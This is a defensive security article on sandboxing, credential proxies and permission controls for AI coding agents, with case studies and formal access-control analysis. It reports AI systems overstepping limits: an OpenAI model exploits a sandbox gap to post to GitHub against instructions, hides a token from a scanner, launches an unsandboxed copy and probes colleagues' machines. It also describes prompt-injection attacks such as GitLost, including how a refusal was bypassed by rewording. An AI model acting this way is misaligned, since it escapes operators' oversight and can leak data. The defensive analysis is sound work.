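An agent sealed inside a virtual machine would be of little use, so Docker provides openings for files, network traffic and credentials. Known flaws are concentrated in these openings. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 flaws published between June and mid-November 2026, and none of their descriptions involves a kernel flaw. The most serious (severity score 9.4) affected file sharing on Macs and let a malicious program reach files outside the shared folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes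 a folder that the operator had attached as read-only but that remained writable by another route.

Twelve flaws in half a year is a lot, but the number also reflects how closely people have examined a new product. The location of the flaws is more informative. Anyone choosing a sandbox should check what it shares with the host as well as whether it has its own kernel.

Shared storage can also connect one sandbox to another. Docker lets agents use a common store of "skills", which are saved instructions and scripts. If a user gives one sandbox write access to this store, its agent can change what agents in other sandboxes later read or run. Docker acknowledges that sandboxes sharing the store are no longer separated from each other. OpenAI's containers similarly lost their separation once they shared a package server.

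### Network access through a proxy

Turning the network off is the simplest form of egress control, and Codex does this by default. The cloud version still has to install packages, so OpenAI divides each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the internet and any secrets the user has provided. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user allows internet access.

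This applies the part of least privilege that limits how long access lasts. It protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages, because a malicious installation script that runs during setup would have access to both the secrets and an open network connection. The agent also can't install a package it turns out to need halfway through, unless the user has opened the network.

Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes send traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command has no other network connection, so a program that ignores the proxy cannot connect. Claude Code's list starts empty, and the user decides whether to allow each new destination as it comes up.

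Code in a sandbox may be able to write to an allowed destination as well as read from it. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can give the code a way to send data out. The npm package registry uses the same address for downloading and publishing packages, so a list of allowed addresses can't permit one and block the other. Docker's default list of allowed addresses includes a wildcard that covers many Google services beyond AI, and Docker advises users to remove entries they don't need.

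The proxy may also misidentify the destination. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the name the program supplies. A program may be able to hide a forbidden destination behind an allowed name. According to Docker, the proxy in Docker Sandboxes decrypts web traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. That allows a better check, but the proxy can then read everything the agent sends and receives, including credentials.

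Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, it can reach services that the command cannot. Until a recent version, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address that an allowed domain name resolved to, even one on the user's machine. It now refuses most such addresses, including the one from which cloud machines can get credentials. This prevents a form of server-side request forgery, the type of flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet through Artifactory.

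Domain name lookups need limits too. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker's list of allowed destinations had not applied to these lookups, so a program could send data out in the names it looked up. Docker disclosed the flaw in June, three months before an agent at OpenAI got past its restrictions through a gap in the same kind of service.

File and network limits also depend on each other. An agent that can read private keys can leak them if it has a network connection, and one that can rewrite system files may be able to give itself that connection. Anthropic therefore tells users to check that an exception to one kind of limit does not undo a restriction of the other kind.

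### Credentials that stay outside

An agent needs credentials for its model provider and often for GitHub or a package registry. The easy method is to put them in the sandbox, where any program may be able to read them. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes one such vulnerability. Daytona, which rents out cloud sandboxes, had kept a credential in the memory of a program inside them, and its standard sandbox gave users administrator rights. Anyone who could run commands there could therefore read the credential and impersonate the account that had started the sandbox. Daytona fixed this in April, on the day a researcher reported it.

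Docker Sandboxes keeps the real credential on the host, and a proxy adds it to the request when the agent contacts a service. Claude Code offers a similar option, in which commands receive a placeholder that a proxy replaces with the real credential. A malicious package that copies the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere.

The package can still use the credential while running in the sandbox. If the proxy adds a GitHub token with write access to a repository, any program whose requests receive that token can change the repository. By default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that uses the user's private keys to log in to other machines. The keys stay on the host, but every process in the sandbox can request a login or a signature. A hidden credential therefore still needs narrow permissions.

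The proxy also needs rules for where each credential may go. In Claude Code, a user can name the destinations for a masked credential. If the user names none, the proxy supplies the real value to every allowed destination, including any unrelated to that credential.

### CVE-2026-136998: the right service, the wrong destination

On 30 November 2026, Docker patched a flaw in its sandboxes that could leak secrets. The flaw involved kits, add-on packages that set up a particular agent and can come from third parties. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leak, explains how the approval worked.

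When a developer first approved a kit, Docker recorded which destinations could receive the developer's key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and did not compare the destination with the record. If the kit's publisher, or someone who had taken over the kit, released an update with a different destination, Docker's proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

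The virtual machine worked as designed. No program escaped, and the key never entered the sandbox. But the proxy sent the key to the wrong place because it followed a kit that had changed since the developer approved it. Saltzer and Schroeder had objected to relying on old checks for this reason, though in this case the request had changed rather than the permission.

An administrator looking for a theft in the logs would have seen an ordinary entry, because the logs recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

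Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test credential for Anthropic. According to PCQuest (2026), it affected versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0, as well as 13 services that used the same code. The findings do not confirm any widespread attacks. An attacker would first have had to control a kit that developers already used. That is an obstacle, but the npm worms showed how quickly attackers can take over trusted packages.

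Version 0.55.0 restricts kits to the approved destinations and treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing, a fail-safe default. The upgrade can't protect a key that has already leaked. PCQuest advises developers to replace any key that may have leaked and to use keys with narrow permissions. A separate key for each project would also limit the harm from a theft and show which project the key came from.

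### OpenAI's model that posted to GitHub

In the Docker case, a sandbox could hold while the software around it failed. At OpenAI, a model in internal use got through the sandbox itself to do something fairly ordinary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes this model, which was built to work on its own for very long periods.

OpenAI had the model attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. After about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox that let it reach GitHub, and it opened pull request 287 on the contest's public repository.

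The contest's instructions were honest and written for ordinary participants, but they had the same effect as a prompt injection attack because the model put them ahead of its operator's instructions. Filters for malicious text would not have flagged them.

Earlier models had given up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them. The weakness was presumably there then too, so their failures were only weak evidence that the sandbox was secure. An operator who switches to a more persistent model should test the sandbox again.

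GitHub also requires a login to open a pull request, and OpenAI does not say whose login the model used. Without a usable login, the model could not have posted, even with an open connection. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm, but if the model had posted a password or a private file, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

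In another task, the same model disguised an access token so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

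Some of those misses would still concern an administrator. In one, the model started a second copy of Codex with the sandbox and approvals turned off, although the job did not need it. If the operating system enforces the first copy's limits, the second copy inherits them, but limits that exist only in the application may not apply to it. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees. The monitor missed this, but the permissions on the machines blocked the logins.

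OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the post. That statement covers only internal use of this one model and excludes the hacking tests in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier.

### Scoring a sandbox in seven layers

The word "sandbox" can mean anything from a setting that a program may ignore to a separate machine with no network. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, is meant to help people compare these different kinds of sandbox. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes the taxonomy. The article's author heads Coder, which sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in how customers compare them.

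The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the program is asked to cooperate and can ignore the limit.
- 2: software enforces the limit, and the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
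- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can reverse it once it applies.
- 4: the limit is structural, meaning that the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust the layer. Rules then combine the scores. For example, a sandbox counts as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

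A setting that directs programs to a proxy scores 1 on the strength scale, because a program can ignore it and connect directly. If the sandbox also removes every other connection, as Claude Code's does on Linux, programs can connect only through the proxy. The scale distinguishes these two arrangements, which may look identical in a list of features.

But the scale measures how a limit is enforced, not whether it is the right limit. It gives a credential proxy as an example of strength 4, since the secret is absent from the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes had such a proxy, but at one point the proxy could send keys to destinations nobody had approved. Similarly, a virtual machine may score 4 for separation while sharing a project folder whose contents will later run on the host.

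The scheme also advises operators to combine products and count the best score at each layer. This can overstate their combined protection, because products may weaken each other. For example, Claude Code's Linux sandbox often can't start inside an ordinary container unless the user turns on a mode that, according to Anthropic, "considerably weakens security". The container may make up for the loss, but an operator would have to test the combination to find out.

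The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation, and discloses which scores are unverified. Docker's "read-only" folder, which remained writable, would have scored well based on its documentation. The project also supplies a program that tests a real sandbox against its claims, and scores based on those tests would be more trustworthy.

The TechRadar article tried to score the OpenAI environment behind the Hugging Face attack, but the public statements it used lacked the details for several layers. It also identified two omissions in the scheme. The scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing its credentials. It also scores whether records exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how soon an alert reaches a person.

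## Taking write permission away from the agent

Even a well-sandboxed agent usually has to change something outside its sandbox, if only the labels on an issue. One approach is to let the agent read and propose changes while a separate program makes them. The agent then needs no write permission, and the program can check each proposal before acting on it.

GitHub built this approach into Agentic Workflows, a tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub released it to everyone on 28 October 2026, after a technical preview in February and a public preview in June. A maintainer describes the job in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into ordinary build instructions with fixed permissions.

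GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why an agent needs this extra machinery. Programs in a GitHub Actions job normally share one machine, and all of them can read the secrets on it. This is convenient for scripts the maintainers wrote themselves, but GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

### One bug report, from filing to label

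Suppose a stranger reports a crash, and the maintainer has set up an agent to label new issues. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages the report passes through:

1. A preliminary job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow may do so, and cleans the text. It strips control characters, disables phrases that would notify people or close other issues, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long text.
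2. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. Its web traffic goes through a firewall with a list of allowed sites, and the keys for the model and for GitHub stay in other containers.
3. The agent calls a tool that records its request, in effect "add the label 'bug' to this issue". The job saves the request as structured data and changes nothing on GitHub.
4. Another job gives the saved request, any proposed code and the original prompt to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and broken rules. This job can't write to the repository either. If it returns a fail, the workflow stops. Fixed filters also check that the maintainer allowed this type of request and that the agent hasn't made too many, for example more than three pull requests in a run.
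5. A final job, with permission to write to issues and nothing else, adds the label.

The maintainer can also require a person's approval before any write job starts.

If the agent obeys a prompt injection in the bug report, it can request a wrong label but not a release, because the maintainer never listed a release as an allowed output. An attacker might still try the build cache, the probable route in the Cline case. In March, GitHub (2026) added "integrity-isolated cache storage" to the tool. Judging by the name, this feature addresses that danger.

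Dividing the work between two jobs is not enough if the agent's job also holds tokens, as it did in Codex's issue sorter. The preliminary check on who may start the agent is also uncommon. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 add-on components for AI-assisted work in GitHub Actions, and only 21 offered any control over who could trigger them.

### Where the protection stops

The checking agent in stage 4 uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions, so text that fools one may well fool the other. The fixed filters don't have this weakness, but they can only enforce rules that somebody can state exactly. For instance, they can count pull requests but can't detect whether the code in one is malicious.

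GitHub's threat model also excludes covert channels, such as the timing and load signals that Lampson described in 1973. This seems reasonable for an agent that sorts bug reports, since a stranger who wants to extract data has easier options, such as a public comment.

Configuration matters more in practice. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly. By default, the compiler runs in strict mode, which rejects direct write permissions. A maintainer who finds the permitted outputs too limited may be tempted to turn strict mode off, which would give the agent the kind of access the design was meant to remove.

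### GitLost, a leak through a permitted comment

In July 2026, during the public preview of Agentic Workflows, the security company Noma got an agent to publish a private file. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that could read all of an organisation's repositories, public and private, and post comments on issues. In a public repository, the researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales manager. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment.

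Noma used its own repositories, so nobody lost any data. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction when it was given on its own, but complied once the researchers reworded it as a continuation of the model's existing task.

The maintainer had allowed every action in this attack. The workflow let the agent read private files and request comments, and a comment is among the mildest things an agent can write. The danger came from giving an agent with both permissions text from a stranger. Taking away write permission protects the repository from unwanted changes, but the agent can still leak anything it can read through any text it is allowed to make public.

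Noma says no code change can fix the flaw, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, reports that GitHub changed its documentation afterwards. Noma is right that no patch will reliably stop a language model from following a stranger's text, but ordinary code can keep private repository content out of public comments, however the stranger phrases the request. GitHub had said in March it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Rojas reports that the October release added "enclaves" intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

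### Progent: a rule for every tool call

GitHub's maintainers fix an agent's permissions before it starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing them during the task. Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows, which is a fail-safe default.

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be sent to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs to read mail, look up the account name and send a Slack message. A language model proposes rules for these three tools, and somebody approves them. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule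 to that recipient.

One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

An attacker could try to fool the model that writes the rules as well. Progent therefore treats updates differently depending on whether they add permissions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, then changing P to P′ is a narrowing when

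A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, can settle this without any judgement by a language model. Narrowings take effect immediately, while expansions need approval. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

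This guarantee covers only changes to the policy, so the initial policy may still be wrong. It also depends on the approver. An operator can set Progent to refuse every expansion, ask a person, or approve every expansion automatically, but automatic approval removes the protection.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed their tasks about as well as before.

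A later paper, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), criticizes Progent for checking only tool calls, which leaves an attacker able to corrupt the text an agent gives its user. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but accepts any message. The paper also warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The last criticism seems to apply to an earlier version of Progent, or to one that approves expansions automatically, because the solver now catches every expansion.

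Coding agents are harder to restrict this way. Progent works well when a tool does one thing and its arguments describe that thing, as with sending an email. But a command that runs a project's tests looks harmless and can execute any code in the project. A rule can allow or block the command, but a sandbox still has to limit what the command does.

### CaMeL: a plan that strangers can't rewrite

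CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to keep untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent takes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged language model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

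Suppose a maintainer asks for the newest bug report to be summarised and the summary posted to the team's private channel. Before either model has read the report, the privileged model writes a three-step plan: fetch the report, have the quarantined model summarise it, and post the summary to the channel. If the report contains an instruction to post a password on a public site, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but it can't add a step to the plan or change where the summary is posted.

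Recording where each value came from lets a policy keep untrusted values out of sensitive places. If a plan takes an email address from a document, the interpreter records that the address came from the document and not from the user, so a policy can block private files from being sent there. In GitLost, the interpreter would have marked the file as private, and a similar policy could have kept it out of a public comment even though the workflow allowed comments.

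*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more cautious about its guarantees, because CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python whose remaining features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper suggests a stricter language. It also recommends using CaMeL alongside a sandbox because they catch different things. For example, a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one carrying stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

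CaMeL works least well on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, and nobody can plan that task without reading the email. Debugging is similar, because each error message determines what to try next. CaMeL therefore suits routine jobs such as sorting issues better than open-ended repairs. Progent can follow a changing task, but somebody has to approve new permissions along the way.

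### Credentials for one task

Whichever program does the writing needs a credential, and the harm from a mistake depends on what that credential allows. A credential for a single task is limited in scope (the actions and objects it covers, such as writing to issues in one repository), audience (the service that should accept it, so a copy sent anywhere else is useless) and lifetime (how long it works). The token npm issues for trusted publishing is narrow in all three respects.

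These limits work only if the receiving service checks them, and one of the exploited Artifactory flaws was a failure to check them.

In Agentic Workflows, the maintainer sets the agent's scope in a few lines of the workflow file. In GitHub's example, the agent may read code and build records and may request new issues and comments. Each write job then gets only the permissions its type of output requires. Adding a label requires write access to issues, but opening a pull request also requires write access to the repository's code. This makes the pull-request job much more powerful, so a flaw in it would be more serious.

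In June, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could use the short-lived token GitHub Actions creates for each job, so maintainers no longer had to store a long-lived one. According to GitHub, reading other repositories still requires a personal access token. GitLost relied on that kind of access, so a maintainer who uses only the built-in token avoids this form of the attack.

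### Who decides what a task needs

In that design, the maintainer sets the permissions before anyone knows what the next issue will contain. The permissions have to cover every issue the workflow might handle, so they are usually broader than any particular issue needs.

GitLab (2026) runs each of its scheduled agents under a dedicated account with limited permissions, which makes it easy to tell the agents' actions from a person's. But when somebody asks an agent for help in Slack, the agent runs with that person's own GitLab permissions.

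Borrowing the requester's permissions prevents one kind of confused deputy, because a junior employee can't use the agent to do something only an administrator may do. But if an administrator asks the agent to act on a Slack thread, anyone who wrote in that thread may be able to influence an agent with an administrator's permissions. A dedicated account limits that damage, although everyone who can steer the agent shares the account's permissions. The dedicated account is safer for an unattended agent that reads messages from strangers.

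Replacing a credential doesn't reduce its permissions. GitLab's new feature for leaked tokens revokes the old token and creates another "with the same permissions", so if the old one had too much access, the new one will too until somebody reduces it.

Progent has a language model write the initial policy, which the model can tailor to one request. If a rule is too narrow, the task stops and somebody notices, but a rule that is too broad can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. The solver catches a rule that becomes too broad during the task, but it has nothing to compare the initial policy with.

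Shi and colleagues' attack success rates measure these mistakes only indirectly. A 1.0% success rate could mean that the model almost always wrote a tight policy, or that it often wrote a loose one that the test's attacks didn't exploit. The 6% of updates that needed approval isn't an error rate either, since many expansions are legitimate. Before relying on a model's policies, an operator should have people mark the permissions that a sample of tasks needs, and count how often the model grants more.

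### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs eventually ask a person to approve something, so NVIDIA's warning about people approving requests without looking at them applies here too. The number of requests is growing. Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* cites GitHub's annual report, in which more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

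Progent reduces approval requests by not asking users about updates that narrow an agent's permissions, so only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues conclude that the burden on users is low. That is fair for short office tasks, but at the same rate a coding run with 500 updates would still produce 30 requests. Agentic Workflows instead holds an agent's proposals until the run ends, so a reviewer can consider them together.

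Another response is to let a model handle the easy requests. Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* describes an option that GitHub made generally available for its Copilot coding agent on 26 October. Before the agent runs a command, opens a file or visits a web address, a language model assesses the request. It approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and leaves the rest to the user. Companies can turn the option off, or keep it but forbid the setting that approves every request.

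Letting a model approve commands that look clearly safe is better than relying on a tired person who approves everything, but worse than relying on an attentive one. It also gives an attacker a new target, because a harmful command will run if the model mistakes it for a clearly safe one. This approach makes most sense inside a sandbox that would contain the damage from a wrong approval.

### Useful work that narrow permissions block

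Agents need a lot of access to do useful work, and GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from them involves a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent relies on compilers, scripts and other programs already on the build machine. Reinstalling them all inside its container would take extra work and require more openings in the firewall.

As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's existing files and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. A more permissive mode also lets the agent write to the machine's home and temporary folders, and passes some of the machine's settings to the agent. More programs work this way, but the agent's separation from the machine depends on GitHub hiding the right folders.

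The benchmark results suggest that narrow permissions do little to hinder tasks that a few well-defined tools can complete. They are weaker evidence about building software, where an agent may legitimately need a package or command that nobody foresaw. If a blocked agent has no easy way to request what it needs, its operator will probably grant broad access in advance. A quick way to approve one extra permission for one run therefore improves both security and convenience. Error messages that explain why a call failed do too, because the agent can then try another permitted route or report that it is stuck.

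### Harmful changes that look harmless

Someone reviewing an agent's pull request may read the agent's summary more carefully than the code. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* showed that a malicious package could alter the instructions Codex reads, so that Codex added an unwanted delay to a program and left it out of the summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of having a malicious package. That is true of access, since the package could already run code, but the change arrived in a pull request from a tool the reviewer trusted, with a description that gave no reason to look for it.

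NVIDIA recommends pinning packages to exact versions, protecting an agent's instruction files and having a separate agent check the changes. Reviewers can also ignore the summary and start from the list of changed files, which GitHub generates from the code.

For the most sensitive files, a fixed rule is more dependable than a reviewer. GitHub suggests telling the checking agent to look for changes to build instructions and installation scripts. A maintainer could go further and have the write job reject any proposal that changes them, so that a person has to make those edits. This would block some legitimate repairs, but few agents that sort issues or update documentation need to edit a release workflow.

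The rule has to apply before a pull request is opened. At Hugging Face, an unapproved draft pull request was enough to run the agents' code on a build machine. If a project tests pull requests automatically, the job that opens them needs the same scrutiny as one that runs commands, and the test machine should not hold any credentials that the agent was denied.

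## What the cases share and which controls would have stopped them

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a login for installing packages. Cline's issue-sorting agent had a shell on a machine that GitHub discarded after each job, and that shell probably led to a software release. Neither risk is obvious from the permission itself, so an operator also has to consider what other programs will do with an agent's requests and files.

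### An exact definition of effective reach

An agent's effective reach is the smallest set of permissions that contains everything the operator has granted and obeys two rules:

- The writing rule: whoever can write what a process will run gains that process's permissions.
- The request rule: whoever can make a service send requests gains that service's network access.

If G is the set of granted permissions, and F(S) is a set S together with everything the two rules add to it in one step, then the calculation runs

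R₀ = G, Rₖ₊₁ = F(Rₖ),

until a step adds nothing new. With a finite number of permissions it must end, because no step removes anything. The word "smallest" matters because the set of all permissions also obeys both rules, but is useless as a description of any particular agent. A credential counts as whatever it allows, so a program that can read a release token has permission to release.

Suppose an operator gives an agent a login to a package proxy that can contact the internet. The login lets the agent request packages and, through an oversight, save files. A build job installs its tools from the proxy and can use a release token for the company's library, which customers install.

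| Step | Why the reach grows | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's grants | Requesting packages from the proxy and saving files on it |
| 1 | Request rule: the proxy fetches things for the agent | The proxy's access to the internet |
| 2 | Writing rule: the build job runs tools stored on the proxy | The build job's permissions, including use of the release token |
| 3 | Writing rule: customers run whatever the token publishes | The permissions of the library on every customer's machine |

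If a customer's machine holds its own publishing token, the writing rule applies again, which is how the npm worms spread. Otherwise the calculation ends here. Taking away the agent's permission to save files removes steps 2 and 3 but leaves the internet access. Limiting the proxy's outside connections removes that access but leaves steps 2 and 3.

The request rule deliberately assumes the worst, because the operator cannot know whether a proxy fetches only packages or has a request-forgery flaw that may let it fetch anything. The writing rule applies even without a flaw. Olson's *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard to contain* describes research on the coding tools Cursor, Codex CLI and Antigravity in which the AI wrote code and got trusted software outside its sandbox to run it, without ever breaking out directly.

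The writing rule also covers prompt injection, if "run" includes a language model following the text it reads. Anyone who filed an issue with Cline could include instructions that the agent would follow, and so could use its shell, then gain the nightly job's permissions through the cache, and then get the npm token.

### Biba's rule against trusting less trusted writers

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model prohibits the situation that the writing rule describes. The model ranks programs and data by how trustworthy they are. A program may not write to anything ranked above it, so an issue-sorting job could not change what a release job uses. A program also may not read anything ranked below it, so a release job could not load files saved by a less trusted job.

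Under GitHub's June change to build caches, jobs that strangers can start may read the shared cache but not write to it, which follows the ban on writing upwards. Khan's advice to build releases without a cache follows the ban on reading downwards.

Hardly anyone could build modern software under both bans. A release job would have to refuse every package from a stranger, and a coding agent could never contribute to a product, because its code would rank below the machines that run it. In practice, somebody has to check a file and then promote it to a higher rank, for example after reviewing a change or comparing a package's digest. An attacker who can fake the check can promote any file, so the approval notes that some projects leave in public GitHub threads are a poor basis for promotion.

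### When the question has an answer

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way for a particular user to get access to a file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalized the question. Its model records permissions in a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object they might act on, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights or creates new rows and columns. The "safety" problem is to determine whether a user or program can ever acquire a particular right to an object.

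Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. Commands of this kind can imitate any computer program, using the table as memory. A programmer can write them so that a right leaks exactly when the imitated program halts, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt.

It is easy to read too much into this. The proof rules out a single method that works for all systems, but an administrator may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. Harrison and colleagues identified restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. (Tripunitara and Li of Purdue University later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard one such case is, and supplied a corrected proof.)

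In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the answer can be found in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. This work became known as the take-grant model, and Lipton and Snyder developed it further in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977). The model represents programs as points and rights as arrows between them. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A program with the "grant" right over another can pass its own rights to it. Programs can also create new points and give up rights.

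If every point is an active program and all of them cooperate, a program can obtain any right that another program holds, as long as an unbroken chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. Each arrow can point in either direction, and a computer can check for such a chain by following the arrows. Assuming that every program cooperates is quite reasonable for agents that post credentials for each other on a message board, though it is pessimistic for human users.

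The question is easier here because the take-grant model fixes its rules in advance, while Harrison and colleagues let a designer invent any command. The two rules for effective reach are also fixed, so the calculation is quick. Drawing the arrows correctly is much harder. Cline's maintainers could have traced the path to npm by hand if they had known that every job shared a cache. The arrows can also change while the system runs, as they did when OpenAI's agents installed plugins on Artifactory that gave it new abilities.

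Jingxuan He, an ExploitGym researcher, wants formal proof that a model cannot break out of a test, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Such a proof is possible for a small system with fixed rules. But it would apply only to the system as described, and a program with an unknown flaw behaves differently from its description.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

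Suppose an agent can contact ten services, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would let the agent take it over. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 50 services it would be about 64%. The 2% is invented for illustration, and it looks too low for Artifactory, where JFrog fixed nine catalogued flaws at once in July. Flaws are also not fully independent, because several services may use the same faulty component. Even so, every service the agent can contact adds some risk, and blocking contact with a service removes its direct risk.

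Sharing discoveries makes an existing flaw far more dangerous. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. If they work alone, about one agent gets out on average. If they share discoveries, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the flaw, and then all 1,200 can use it, so about 840 could get out on average. These numbers are also invented, and not all real agents would read the message or act on it.

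Agents can also combine discoveries that are useless on their own. One agent finds out where to leave files, another finds a credential, and a third works out what the credential gives access to. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that are not apparent when defenders assess each weakness by itself.

GitLab puts the compromise of OpenAI's package server within roughly the first half hour of the test, although nobody had published the flaws and Artifactory's code is closed. This is weak evidence of how fast an agent starting from scratch would be, because agents had been probing the same product since the spring and the main model had trained while the earlier message board and internet route existed.

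An operator can allow for unknown flaws by assuming, for each service in turn, that the agent has taken it over, and then working out what the agent could reach. In the example, an agent that controls the proxy can change the stored files even if its own login is read-only, and can use them to obtain the release token. The build job therefore needs its own check on what it installs, such as a digest that the operator keeps elsewhere.

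### Six controls against five cases

The table shows the effect of each control on its own, assuming it works as intended. "Stops" means the control would have blocked the route that people or agents used or, for Codex, the route that Depi described. "Slows" means it would have removed part of the route or limited the damage. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the controls in place.

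| Control | OpenAI's package server | Claude on PyPI | Cline | Codex | npm worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials for each workload | Slows: probably blocks the May notes, but the July board needed no login | Does not help: the model opened its own account | Does not help: the job already could not change code, and its cache access was separate | Does not help: the chain used tokens for the cache | Slows: fewer machines hold publishing tokens, but release jobs still need them |
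| No shared writable store | Slows: removes the message boards, but a single agent can still forge requests | Does not help: PyPI accepts packages from anyone with an account | Stops: the build cache was the likely route | Stops: the chain needs the build cache | Does not help: a registry must accept new versions |
| Proxy limited to named registries | Stops: no route to Hugging Face, if a separate firewall enforces the list and the list omits it | Stops: a download-only proxy replaces the open connection | Slows: a stolen token is harder to send out, but planted code can publish directly | Does not help: a release job must be able to reach npm | Slows: secrets are harder to send out, but the worm publishes to a permitted registry |
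| Separate build caches | Does not help: the agents used the package server's store | Does not help: the route involved no build job | Stops: the sorting job cannot plant code for the nightly job | Stops: the labelling job cannot plant code for a stronger job | Does not help: the worm travels inside packages |
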